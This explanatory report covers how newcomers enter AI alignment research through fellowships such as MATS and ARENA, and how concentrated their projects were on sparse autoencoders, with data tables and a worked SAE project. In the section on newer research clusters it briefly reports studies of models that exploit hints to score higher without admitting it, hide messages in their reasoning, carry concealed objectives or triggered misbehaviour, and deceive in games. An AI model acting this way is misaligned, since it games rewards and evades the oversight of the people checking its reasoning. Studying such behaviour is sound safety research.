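# The concentration of newcomer and fellowship projects on fashionable alignment methods

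## How people enter alignment research and what a first project is

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and how to notice when they do not. The field is young, and people mostly enter it through short programmes rather than a degree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, describes the research fellowship as the default way in for researchers and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. Many are newcomers, meaning people in their first year or two of alignment research, usually without a permanent research post.

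Newcomers often pick the same method at the same time. The best-documented case is in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where a great many first projects around 2024 focused on a technique called the sparse autoencoder.

### The usual route

Most people begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a five-day course on AI strategy and a six-day course on technical safety, and both are fairly easy to get into, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants.

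Newcomers next learn to code. The standard curriculum is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London for about 30 people. Anyone can also work through its materials online on their own. The autumn 2026 round began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability and transformers (the design behind current language models), reinforcement learning, model testing, and a small research project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers housing, food and travel. Many fellowship mentors assume that applicants already know this material, so it reaches many more people than those who attend the bootcamp.

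Newcomers often do their first research around this stage. For the final week, ARENA suggests that participants build on a well-known paper about how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The paper traced the answer to a group of components, called a "circuit", and a participant might use the same technique to look for a different circuit. Others start at a hackathon, such as Apart Research's weekend events, where participants have about 48 hours to produce a research report. By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 of these events and submitted 485 reports. A first project can therefore take a weekend or three months, and a count that pools the two gives a hackathon report the same weight as a conference paper.

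The fellowships come next and are much harder to enter. The *Roadmap* guide estimates that SPAR, a large part-time programme, accepted about 20% of people who applied to several of its projects for autumn 2025, while MATS, the best-known full-time programme, accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. It advises doing one or more unpaid part-time programmes first and using the results to apply for the paid ones. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* recommends a similar order, with BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR before MATS. Experienced machine learning researchers can skip most of these steps.

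After a fellowship, people look for a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, start a doctorate, or apply for a grant to continue their research independently. The *Roadmap* guide says the whole move into full-time work takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case. It also gives research output far more weight than a programme's name on a CV, and ranks a paper at a top conference above a preprint or a forum post. A first project is therefore a credential as well as a way to learn, so newcomers have a reason to prefer work they can finish and publish quickly.

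### What a fellowship provides

A fellowship gives newcomers some weeks or months to do research under a mentor, usually with funding. The one with the most published data is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025. In 2026 MATS also moved to three cohorts a year. The autumn cohort lasted ten weeks and ended on December 4, and MATS paid its fellows $5,000 a month. The winter cohort lasts twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and MATS will pay $6,400 a month and cover housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

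MATS fellows normally work 40 hours a week, including at least an hour with their mentor. Most also meet with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project and helps when it gets stuck. A stream consists of one or more mentors and the fellows they supervise. According to *Applying to MATS*, most fellows work out the scope of an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks, though some mentors assign the direction. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. For experimental work, MATS expects them to have produced a paper, a set of tests for models, open-source software or a technical report by then.

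Ten or twelve weeks is a short time to produce a paper, and many projects continue past that. MATS offers an extension of six to twelve months with a higher stipend, and more than 80% of those who apply for the extension get it.

Other programmes vary the format:

- SPAR pairs people with mentors for three months of remote, part-time work, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.
- LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four in London for 13 weeks, pays each of them £15,000 and has every team write a paper.
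- AI Safety Camp runs online for three months, with teams working on projects that the organisers have selected beforehand.
- Apart Research invites the best hackathon teams into a four-to-six-week "studio" and then a fellowship of four to six months.
- In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend three months in London on an AI governance project of their own choice.

A "newcomer" is new to alignment and its methods but may already know very well how to run an experiment. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, but the *Roadmap* guide reports, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or the equivalent.

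### The main kinds of research

Programmes sort their projects under broad labels, or tracks. The names differ, but most technical and policy projects fall under one of these:

- Interpretability explains a model's behaviour, mostly by studying its internal workings.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do when it has the chance.
- Oversight and control covers ways for people to check work that they could not easily do themselves, and safeguards that should hold even if a model works against them.
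- Governance studies how governments and companies manage advanced AI, and how they ought to.
- Theory relies on mathematics and philosophy more than on experiments; one MATS stream, for example, tries to clarify when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

These labels partly reflect how programs choose to group projects. MATS now has seven tracks, and none is called interpretability. Its largest track, "Empirical", combines interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control, and is for anyone whose main tool is machine learning engineering. Counting MATS fellows by track would therefore show a heavy concentration in "Empirical" but not how many fellows study a model's internals. The categories also overlap. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, looks for fellows with strong mathematics to work on a theory of how neural networks produce their behaviour, which is effectively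 interpretability.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations, and the next layer computes new lists from these. The activations hold the information the model has computed about the text so far. They are hard to interpret one number at a time because a single neuron (one position in the list) often responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

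A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations of one token at one layer, a list *z* of *d* numbers, and rewrites them as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its first part, the encoder, multiplies *z* by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (the operation "ReLU"):

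h = ReLU(z · W_enc + b_enc)

The output *h* has *m* entries, one for each dictionary item, and *m* is much larger than *d*. Each entry gives the strength of its item in this particular token. The decoder then multiplies every item by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximate copy of the original activations:

ẑ = h · W_dec + b_dec

The dictionary itself is the matrix W_dec. Each of its rows is one item, a list of *d* numbers that marks out a direction in the space of activations. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a large body of text:

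L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The term ‖z − ẑ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The sparsity penalty is ‖h‖₁, the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a weight α that the researcher chooses. If there were no penalty, the SAE could copy its input well without separating anything.

For example, let *z* be (3, 4), and let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times (1, 0) plus four times (0, 1) gives *z* exactly, with a penalty of 7α. Five times (0.6, 0.8) also gives *z* exactly, but the penalty is only 5α, so the description with one item has the lower loss. The penalty also makes the reconstruction a little too weak. With α = 1, a strength of 4.5 gives a total loss of 4.75, lower than the 5 for the exact copy. A larger α means fewer active items but a worse copy, so the researcher has to choose a compromise.

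Training does not specify what the items should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards, either by finding the text where an item is most active or by calculating which output words it makes more likely. Shu and colleagues show one item that is strongly active in a passage about starch, cooking pits and ovens. It makes "food", "Foods", "FOOD" and "products" more likely, and various unrelated words in several languages less likely. A reader would probably label it "food", but that label is an interpretation of a sample of text, and the item may also respond to things outside the sample.

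A newcomer can change many parts of the recipe, such as the activation function, the form of the penalty, the layer, or the model. Shu and colleagues list 13 variants of the basic design and date 11 of them to 2024.

A linear probe uses the same activations to detect a single property. The researcher picks the property, such as whether a statement is false, and collects activations from examples with and without it. Training then finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that the score *w* · *z* + *b* is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A probe needs labelled examples, which an SAE does not, and it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for. It may also fail on text unlike its training examples, a weakness that one project in the 2026 AI Safety Camp set out to study.

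The two methods have different uses, but researchers can compare them directly by training one classifier on the raw activations *z* and another on the SAE's strengths *h*, then checking which detects the property better. If the dictionary has separated the concepts, the classifier trained on *h* should do so at least some of the time.

### Interpretability, mechanistic interpretability and SAEs

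A claim that "most newcomers do interpretability" can refer to groups of very different sizes, depending on how "interpretability" is defined. The broadest definition includes some projects in the MATS stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that read and edit the reasoning a model writes out before its answer without examining the model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability is a narrower category that tries to identify the internal computations behind a behaviour, as the GPT-2 circuit work did. SAEs are one approach within mechanistic interpretability, and many mechanistic projects never use them. People may disagree about whether linear probing counts as mechanistic, because a successful probe shows that information is present in a model's internals but not that the model uses it.

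In a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows, 40 do interpretability, 25 of those do mechanistic work, and 10 of those 25 use an SAE. Any of these three figures could describe concentration, the degree to which a cohort's projects fall under one method or track, depending on the question. But only the 10 measures how exposed the cohort is if SAEs disappoint. Even that figure depends on whether it includes fellows who don't study SAEs but use one briefly as a tool, such as for a week on a control project.

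### The question and three views of it

A method is fashionable when its share of new projects rises quickly because others are using it, whatever its merit. The question is whether newcomers and the field are worse off when so many first projects use a fashionable method, and whether programmes should respond.

Some people argue that a popular method makes the best first project because the tools, the tutorials and people who can help are already there. Critics answer that newcomers crowd into what is easy and admired, and give too little weight to their own judgement of what matters. Others argue that a fellowship should support a variety of research directions, because nobody can tell in advance which will work. The disagreement is largely about facts: who chooses the method, what the projects produced, and what happened to the newcomers when the method lost favour.

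## How concentrated the projects have been

Most of the evidence on what newcomers work on comes from MATS, which has published the share of projects in each area or lists of papers for several of its cohorts. Interpretability was already a major subject there before SAEs became popular. In summer 2023, about one-fifth of the projects were on mechanistic interpretability and about one-third were on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, according to MATS's *summer 2023* page. The cohort's 60 fellows worked in 12 research areas. By the following winter, interpretability was by far the largest subject.

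### Three figures for one cohort

The winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows, and MATS has given three figures for the place of interpretability in their work:

- 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability.
- 37% of the talks featured mechanistic interpretability.
- 44% of the fellows' research was on interpretability, with 18% on evaluations and demonstrations and 17% on oversight and control.

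Interpretability filled the first of the closing symposium's two days and accounted for 52% of the talks. Mechanistic interpretability, a narrower category, accounted for 37%. The difference of 15 percentage points comes from talks on other kinds of interpretability, which might include changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations without working out why the edit has that effect.

It is less clear why interpretability had 52% of the talks but only 44% of the research. One explanation is that a talk could "feature" interpretability without being mainly about it. A fellow who tested models for deception and trained a linear probe along the way might count towards the 52% but not the 44%. A less likely explanation is that fellows working on other topics shared talks more often. If four of ten fellows each gave an interpretability talk alone and the other six presented in pairs, interpretability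 would have 40% of the fellows but four of the seven talks, or 57%. In this cohort, though, teamwork may well have lowered interpretability's share of the talks, because Neel Nanda's fellows worked on mechanistic interpretability in pairs. That would have reduced the number of interpretability talks if each pair gave only one.

The 44% figure, about 28 people, is the most useful of the three for judging how many newcomers depended on one field, because it appears to count each fellow's research under only one heading. Ten fellows were in Nanda's stream, so one mentor supervised more than a third of the interpretability fellows and about a sixth of the whole cohort.

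Mechanistic interpretability accounted for one-fifth of projects in summer 2023 and 37% of talks the following winter. Even allowing for the difference between counting projects and counting talks, its share rose a great deal in half a year.

### Measuring the spread

The share of the largest track is an incomplete measure of concentration. A cohort with 44% of its fellows in interpretability and everyone else in one other track is more concentrated than a cohort with 44% in interpretability and the rest spread over ten tracks. A common way to capture the difference is to square each track's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

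N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Here *k* is the number of tracks, and s₁, s₂ and so on are their shares. N is the number of equally sized tracks that would be just as concentrated. Four tracks with 25% each give an N of 4. If one track has 85% and three others have 5% each, N is about 1.4, because squaring gives the large track most of the weight. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

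For winter 2023-24, the squares of the three known shares add up to about 0.255 (0.44² + 0.18² + 0.17²). MATS did not break down the remaining 21% of the research. N is 3.3 if that remainder was all one track, which would add 0.044 to the sum, and 3.9 if it was split among many tiny subjects, which would add almost nothing. The cohort was therefore about as concentrated as one with three or four equal tracks.

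For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35% and raise oversight and control to 27%, with evaluations almost unchanged at 17%. Interpretability would still have been the largest track. The same calculation gives an N between 3.7 and 4.5. This range overlaps with the one for winter only because 21% is again unaccounted for. If the remainder had the same make-up both times, the plan would raise N by a modest 0.4 or 0.5.

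The share of mentors working on mechanistic interpretability also fell, by one mentor's count, from 35% in winter 2023-24 (about 8 of 23) to 28% in summer 2024 (11 of 39). Their number still rose because the programme had grown. It is hard to infer the number of fellows from the number of mentors, since most mentors have far fewer than the ten fellows Nanda had in winter 2023-24.

### After the rebalancing

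In winter 2024-25, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in favour of evaluations and of oversight and control, as part of an effort to support a more varied set of research directions. This is the cohort with the most complete figures, because MATS published a breakdown of the people who applied to be mentors, the mentors it accepted and the fellows:

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
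|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| N | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

"Agency" covers theoretical work on how ideal agents behave, how they interact and how to align them with each other.

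Interpretability was the most common field among mentor applicants but only the third most common among the mentors MATS accepted. It made up a larger share of fellows than of mentors, because interpretability mentors took on an average of 2.6 fellows each and governance mentors 1.3. Even so, its share of fellows fell from 44% to 23% in a year.

With all five shares known, N for the fellows is 4.4, close to the five-track maximum of 5 and above the previous winter's 3.3 to 3.9. But selection did not make the cohort more even than the pool of mentor applicants, which had an N of 4.8. It mainly changed which track was the largest. A cohort with 31% in oversight and control has the same N as one with 31% in interpretability if the other shares are the same, so N does not measure whether a programme favours the right field.

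N also depends heavily on how finely a programme divides its tracks. If MATS had already merged the first three tracks in the table into "Empirical", as it does now, 59 of the 77 fellows would have been in that track, and N would have been 1.6 with the same fellows and projects. Comparing N between years or programmes only makes sense when their tracks are similar.

Another problem is that MATS sorted these fellows by their mentor's track, and fellows do not always work on their mentor's main subject. One paper from the cohort, which Nanda co-wrote, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and found that they sometimes gave plausible reasons for answering "yes" to both. The researchers could find these contradictions by reading the models' answers, without examining their activations. If MATS counted the fellows on such projects under interpretability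 because of their mentor, the 23% overestimates the share of fellows who studied models' internals.

Streams grew somewhat over this period. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024-25. Fellows in the same stream often use related methods, so a cohort can become more balanced between tracks even as more of its members depend on the same mentor's choices.

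### The record to 2026

MATS kept the five tracks in summer 2025, but its summary of that cohort does not give the number of fellows in each. An analysis of MATS selection data for summer 2026, dated 10 May 2026, names no author or publisher. The author probably worked for MATS or had its permission to use the data, because the analysis draws on anonymised application records, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey, and makes recommendations for the next selection round.

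The analysis is also uneven in quality. The part that sorts streams by subject, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, estimates which skills help applicants in each kind of stream. It concludes that mathematical skill counts strongly against applicants to control and oversight streams, but its own table shows a small effect in their favour. The list of streams is simpler and easier to trust than these estimates.

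The list covers 34 streams open to people who applied for empirical work. Of these, 8 do interpretability, 11 evaluate dangerous capabilities, 13 do control and oversight, 2 do security and 1 does something else. The numbers add up to 35 because one stream appears under both interpretability and control. The author calls three other placements borderline, but all three are evaluation streams that might instead belong under control or security, so moving them would not change the number for interpretability.

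Interpretability thus had about 24% of the empirical streams. The nearest earlier comparison is with the mentors of winter 2024-25, leaving out governance and agency:

| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors, winter 2024-25 (26 in these tracks) | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Empirical streams, summer 2026 (34) | 24% | 32% | 38% |

The balance had hardly changed in a year and a half. The 2026 list leaves out Nanda's stream because he selects his fellows separately. Including it would bring interpretability to 9 of 35 streams, or 26%. Interpretability's share of fellows might be higher still if his stream remains much larger than average, but the analysis does not include the number of fellows in each stream.

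Interpretability was a smaller part of MATS in 2026 than at its peak in winter 2023-24, but it was still one of the three main fields of empirical work.

### Counting the SAE projects

None of these figures shows how many fellows worked with SAEs. There seems to be no published figure for the 2024 cohorts, but one can be estimated from the papers that MATS lists for each.

Any such count needs a rule for what to include. A paper is *about* SAEs if its main contribution is a new kind of SAE, a way to test SAEs or a finding about how they behave. It *uses* SAEs if its abstract mentions them as a tool for studying something else. One paper from summer 2024 is about SAEs because it introduces "Switch" SAEs, which divide the dictionary among several smaller networks to reduce computation. Another from the same cohort uses SAEs to study how a model represents whether it has information about a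 person or a film, and how this affects its tendency to make up an answer.

The count includes transcoders and crosscoders, which are close relatives of the SAE. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a layer computes, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct the layer's activations. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, usually the same model before and after further training.

Applying this rule to the titles and abstracts on MATS's list for summer 2023, MATS's *winter 2024* page, and the later lists for MATS's summer 2024 cohort and MATS's winter 2024-25 cohort gives the following numbers:

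| Cohort | Papers | On interpretability | About SAEs | Using SAEs | About or using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 7 | 1 (6%) | 0 | 6% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 19 | 9 | 3 (16%) | 0 | 16% |
| Summer 2024 | 35 | 17 | 7 (20%) | 4 | 31% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 49 | 13 | 6 (12%) | 2 | 16% |

The single SAE paper from summer 2023 is the most cited on that cohort's list, with 1,062 citations by August 2026. The share of papers about SAEs rose to 20% in summer 2024 and fell the following winter. Leaving out the transcoder and crosscoder papers lowers both winter figures, to 11% and 10%, but does not change the order.

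A few papers could count either as using SAEs or as being about them. One from summer 2024 uses SAEs to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. It counts as using them, but much of its conclusion is about how well SAEs work for this purpose. Moving it to the other category would raise the share of that summer's papers about SAEs from 20% to 23%.

#### Papers and people

The share of fellows may be quite different from the share of papers, because a fellow can contribute to several papers or to none. MATS names the fellows on each paper separately from the full list of authors. Eight fellows worked on the seven summer 2024 papers about SAEs, and eight others worked on the four papers that used SAEs. In a cohort of about 90, that means 9% of fellows worked on papers about SAEs, and 18% worked on papers that were about SAEs or used them.

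These estimates are low because the list includes only 50 fellows, and they assume that none of the other 40 or so worked with SAEs. If those fellows worked with SAEs at the same rate as the fellows on the list, the shares rise to 16% and 32%. Together, the two ways of counting put the share of summer 2024 projects that were about SAEs between 9% and 20%, and the share that involved them in some way between 18% and 32%.

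The true share may be in the lower part of the range, since interpretability projects seem to lead to listed papers more often than other projects. In summer 2023, a third of the papers were on mechanistic interpretability, but according to MATS only a fifth of the projects were. In winter 2024-25, interpretability accounted for 27% of the papers and 23% of the fellows. The gap looks larger for summer 2024, when 49% of the papers were on interpretability and MATS had planned for 35% of the research, though MATS may also have missed its target. However, these lists leave out work that fellows published only as forum posts, which probably includes some small SAE experiments.

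The count also covers only one programme. LASR Labs, SPAR and AI Safety Camp choose their projects differently, so their shares could be higher or lower.

#### A shift within interpretability

Interpretability's share of the papers barely changed between winter 2023-24 and summer 2024, rising from 47% to 49%. But 11 of the 17 interpretability papers from the summer involved SAEs, up from 3 of 9 in the winter. Fellows in the most popular track were increasingly using the same method. The shares by track, and the N calculated from them, do not show this change.

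SAEs took up less of the list in winter 2024-25, mainly because a smaller proportion of the papers were about interpretability, and because fewer projects used SAEs as a tool. Among the interpretability papers, the proportion about SAEs rose slightly, from 7 of 17 in summer 2024 to 6 of 13. The two projects that used SAEs as a tool that winter were outside interpretability proper. One was an exercise in uncovering a model's hidden objective, and the other studied deception in a game that language models play against each other.

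These numbers are small. With three fewer papers about SAEs in summer 2024, there would have been no decline the following winter. The papers also weren't independent, and a handful of people had a large effect on the totals. At least one of three MATS mentors (Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Lee Sharkey) co-wrote 8 of the 11 papers that involved SAEs in summer 2024. In winter 2024-25, one fellow, David Chanin, worked on four of the six papers about SAEs.

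Even at the height of the SAE wave, most MATS fellows were working on something else, and far fewer worked on SAEs than the 44% figure for interpretability might suggest. SAEs were much more common within interpretability, where about two-thirds of the papers from summer 2024 involved them.

### Newer clusters

If newcomers had moved from SAEs to another fashionable method, it should begin to appear in the winter 2024-25 papers. There are three candidates.

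The clearest growth is in studies of "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. MATS lists 7 such papers among the 49 from that winter (14%), slightly more than the number about SAEs, and none among the 35 from summer 2024. An eighth paper, on whether models can hide messages or reasoning in ordinary-looking text, could also count.

One of the seven studied models that use an illegitimate hint to score higher without mentioning it in their reasoning. The researchers first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced its answer, then trained it further with rewards for following wrong hints. After both steps, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% when the researchers skipped the first step. Another project tested whether models could disguise their reasoning under pressure, and two others looked at how reasoning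 models work internally.

These papers share a subject more than a method. The researchers compared answers, retrained models or edited activations, so the failure of one technique would not affect all the papers, whereas a failure of SAEs would affect all SAE projects. Much of the work would still matter less if future models stopped reasoning in readable text. Apart from imitation, an obvious cause of the growth is the release of DeepSeek R1, an openly available reasoning model that several of these papers study. It came out in January 2025, the month the cohort began. The sharp rise in the number of papers therefore does not by itself show that people chose the subject because others had.

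A smaller group concerns emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Four of the 49 papers deal with it or with closely related effects of narrow training, and two of those are an initial report and a later, fuller account of the same discovery. One fellow, Daniel Tan, worked on three of the four. These papers are therefore weak evidence of what newcomers in general were choosing to work on.

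The third candidate is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw or a hidden trait so that they can study it. At least 8 of the 49 papers create or examine such models, including the four on narrow training. In one paper, four teams tried to find an objective that researchers had concealed in a model, and three succeeded. At least 4 of the 35 papers from summer 2024 had already done something similar, for instance by training models to misbehave only when they saw news from after their training data ended. The share rose from at least 11% to at least 16%, so this looks like an established practice that grew somewhat.

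The labels of the 2026 streams are too broad to show whether any of these clusters kept growing. For example, a project on model organisms could fall under interpretability, evaluations or control.

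## The view that a popular method makes the best first project

A first project is mainly training. Few first projects change the field, and the newcomer will probably do better work later, so people who hold this view would choose a project more for how much the newcomer learns per week than for its scientific importance. The project should give quick feedback and cost little to run, and it helps to have worked examples to copy and people who can answer questions. Popular methods usually offer all of this, because their many users have already written the software and the tutorials.

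Neel Nanda presents much of this case in a guide for people entering mechanistic interpretability, updated in September 2025. He considers the field unusually easy to learn alone because of its teaching materials, short feedback loops and modest computing needs, though he does not argue for popular methods as such. He also calls his opinion of the field "incredibly biased".

### Learning in three stages

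Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time they should build a small transformer and learn a few core techniques, including linear probes and activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes). They should also learn to use an SAE, but they do not need to train one.

In the second stage, the newcomer spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After each project, they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what they would do differently. In the third stage, they work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they should switch to something else unless the project is going very well. Eventually, a sprint that goes very well grows into a longer project.

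The order follows from how quickly people find out whether they have done something well:

| Feedback takes | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a direction |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

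Newcomers can find a mistake in their code the same afternoon and try again, perhaps dozens of times in a month. They may need months to notice that they picked a poor research question, so they get very little practice at picking questions in their first year. Nanda therefore tells them to "cheat" and take a well-scoped idea from a mentor or an existing paper. For example, they could replicate the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, then repeat the experiment on a newer model with the same data. Extending the method from refusal to another concept is harder because it requires new data.

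This advice favours popular methods, since a method needs a good number of published papers before beginners have much to extend.

Nanda's record as a mentor gives the approach some support. By 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and this work had led to 15 papers at top conferences. Some of the fellows were completely new to interpretability. But he chose them from a large pool of applicants and met with them regularly, so their success is weak evidence of how well the approach works for someone following it alone.

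### A first SAE project, step by step

Free tools do much of the work in a first SAE project:

- TransformerLens (2022) is a code library for reading and changing a model's activations.
- Neuronpedia (2023) is a website for browsing dictionary items. Users can search Neuronpedia's collection of more than 50 million items and other directions, either by description or by entering a text to see what it activates.
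- SAELens (2024) is a library for training and loading SAEs. An early version of the SAELens documentation already came with three tutorials that run in a web browser.
- Gemma Scope (July 2024) is a collection of ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, released with Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an interactive introduction for beginners. A second collection followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models.

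ARENA also has a chapter on SAEs. Nanda recommends concentrating on the parts about using an existing SAE.

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a model has a dictionary item for "the user is asking for medical advice". They first load a small open model and an SAE that someone else has trained. Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens and Neuronpedia, has example code that does this for Gemma 3 4B in a few lines. The SAE reads layer 17 and has about 16,000 items.

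Next, they write 200 short messages, half of which ask for medical advice, and include some difficult cases, such as a novelist describing a surgeon. They set 100 messages aside and run the other 100 through the model and the SAE. They compare each SAE feature's average strength in the two groups, then read the messages that most strongly activate the features with the largest differences. One feature might look like a good match for requests for medical advice.

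The third step is to test whether the item affects what the model does. Let *hᵢ* be the item's strength and *dᵢ* its direction, which is one row of the dictionary. The newcomer can remove the item from the activations *z*, or add some amount *c* of it:

z′ = z − hᵢ · dᵢ  (remove)

z′ = z + c · dᵢ  (add)

If the model uses the item, removing it might make the model less likely to suggest seeing a doctor, and adding it might bring medical warnings into a conversation about gardening. The newcomer should try several values of *c* and repeat the test with random directions of the same length. As a warning, Nanda describes a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Its inventors thought it worked by adding a meaningful direction, but later researchers found that a random one worked just as well if it was large enough to disrupt the model. *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from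 Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024) provides a notebook for interpreting items and steering a model this way, using the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

Finally, the newcomer trains a linear probe on the first 100 messages and compares it with the item on the 100 they set aside. A common measure for this is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really ask for medical advice) with recall (the share of such messages that the detector flags):

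F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the item is active in 30 of the 50 medical requests and in none of the other messages, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. A probe that flags 45 of the 50 requests and 5 other messages has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9. The probe is the better detector overall, despite its lower precision. The newcomer could then read the 20 requests the item missed. The item may respond to symptoms but not to questions about medication, in which case the original label was wrong.

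The following is a rough estimate of the time this would take someone who has finished Nanda's first month and writes the code without an AI agent:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Load the model and the SAE | 2–4 |
| Write and check the messages | 3–5 |
| Find the item and read examples | 4–6 |
| Remove and add the item | 5–8 |
| Train and compare the probe | 3–5 |
| Write up the results | 4–6 |
| Total | 21–34 |

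The project fits into a working week. Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so one mid-range graphics processor is enough. Renting one for 15 hours at $1 an hour costs $15.

### A theoretical project for comparison

The MATS theory stream's question is when people can justifiably trust an AI system. A newcomer working on it alone would first have to define "trust", and would only find out whether the definition was useful after trying to prove something with it. In Nanda's scheme, choosing a good definition is among the skills that take months to learn. The newcomer would also learn less from getting stuck than in the SAE project, because they may not be able to tell whether the claim they are trying to prove is false or they are missing a standard technique.

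The contrast is weaker inside a fellowship. In winter 2024-25, mentors in MATS's theoretical agency track averaged 1.7 fellows each, fewer than interpretability mentors, so their fellows may well have had more of their mentor's time. A theory mentor can also provide a well-posed problem, and the work needs no computing budget.

Many experiments outside SAE research are just as accessible. Of the seven starter projects Nanda suggests, none is about SAEs, and only two list them among the skills to practise. Another two rely mainly on reading or editing a model's written reasoning, which newcomers can do through a paid API without renting a GPU. His training argument therefore supports small experiments with good tools more than SAEs in particular.

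### Shared tests and people who can help

A popular method also gives newcomers something to measure their work against. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides eight tests for SAEs, with open code and results for more than 200 SAEs. A newcomer who trains a new SAE can compare it with these without having to design the tests or persuade readers that they are fair.

A popular method also gives newcomers more people to ask for help. Nanda advises them to write to a paper's first author, who is often a recent fellow with time to reply, instead of a well-known senior researcher. A method with dozens of recent papers has dozens of such people, and many of them will recognise a common mistake immediately. Without that help, a newcomer who has no mentor might spend weeks on a result caused by a bug.

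But shared tests do not always give quick or cheap feedback. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), SAEBench scores vary so much between runs that small improvements to an SAE's design are hard to evaluate. David Chanin, who worked on both benchmarks, estimates that properly testing a single design change on language models can easily cost more than $1,000. A project that uses a ready-made SAE suits a beginner with $15, but one that tries to improve the design slightly needs a programme to pay for the computing.

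### When fashion starts to matter

Nanda limits the argument to throwaway projects. He tells newcomers not to worry about novelty or fads in their first few weeks of research, but to take both more seriously when they move on to full projects. By a fad he means a line of research that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress and runs into many limitations before the field moves on. People who are still catching up on the literature may not notice that this has happened. He gives three examples:

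- Studying toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, which includes some of his own work. Researchers have established that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real models.
- Finding circuits by intervening on a model's components. The techniques are still useful, but once researchers had found a circuit they often had no obvious next step.
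- Incremental SAE research, meaning small changes to the design or papers that apply SAEs to a new task mainly to see what happens. In September 2025 Nanda thought this fad was at its "tail end", because SAEs had not transformed the field as he had hoped.

He still encourages people to use SAEs as a tool in a broader investigation, especially when they don't know what they are looking for, and to try substantially different ways of learning a dictionary.

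The second example includes the GPT-2 paper that ARENA suggests for its final-week project. This fits Nanda's advice, because the ARENA project is meant as practice. A MATS project is much longer and often leads to a paper, so by his standard fellows should consider whether the method is a fad. This applies to the seven summer 2024 papers about SAEs, though Nanda thinks such work made some sense while SAEs still looked as if they might be a breakthrough. A fellow starting the same kind of project in late 2025 would have needed a better reason.

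#### Do newcomers make the switch?

No published data seems to track newcomers from their practice projects to their later ones. Nanda writes that he often sees new people working on topics he considers exhausted, so at least some do not switch in time.

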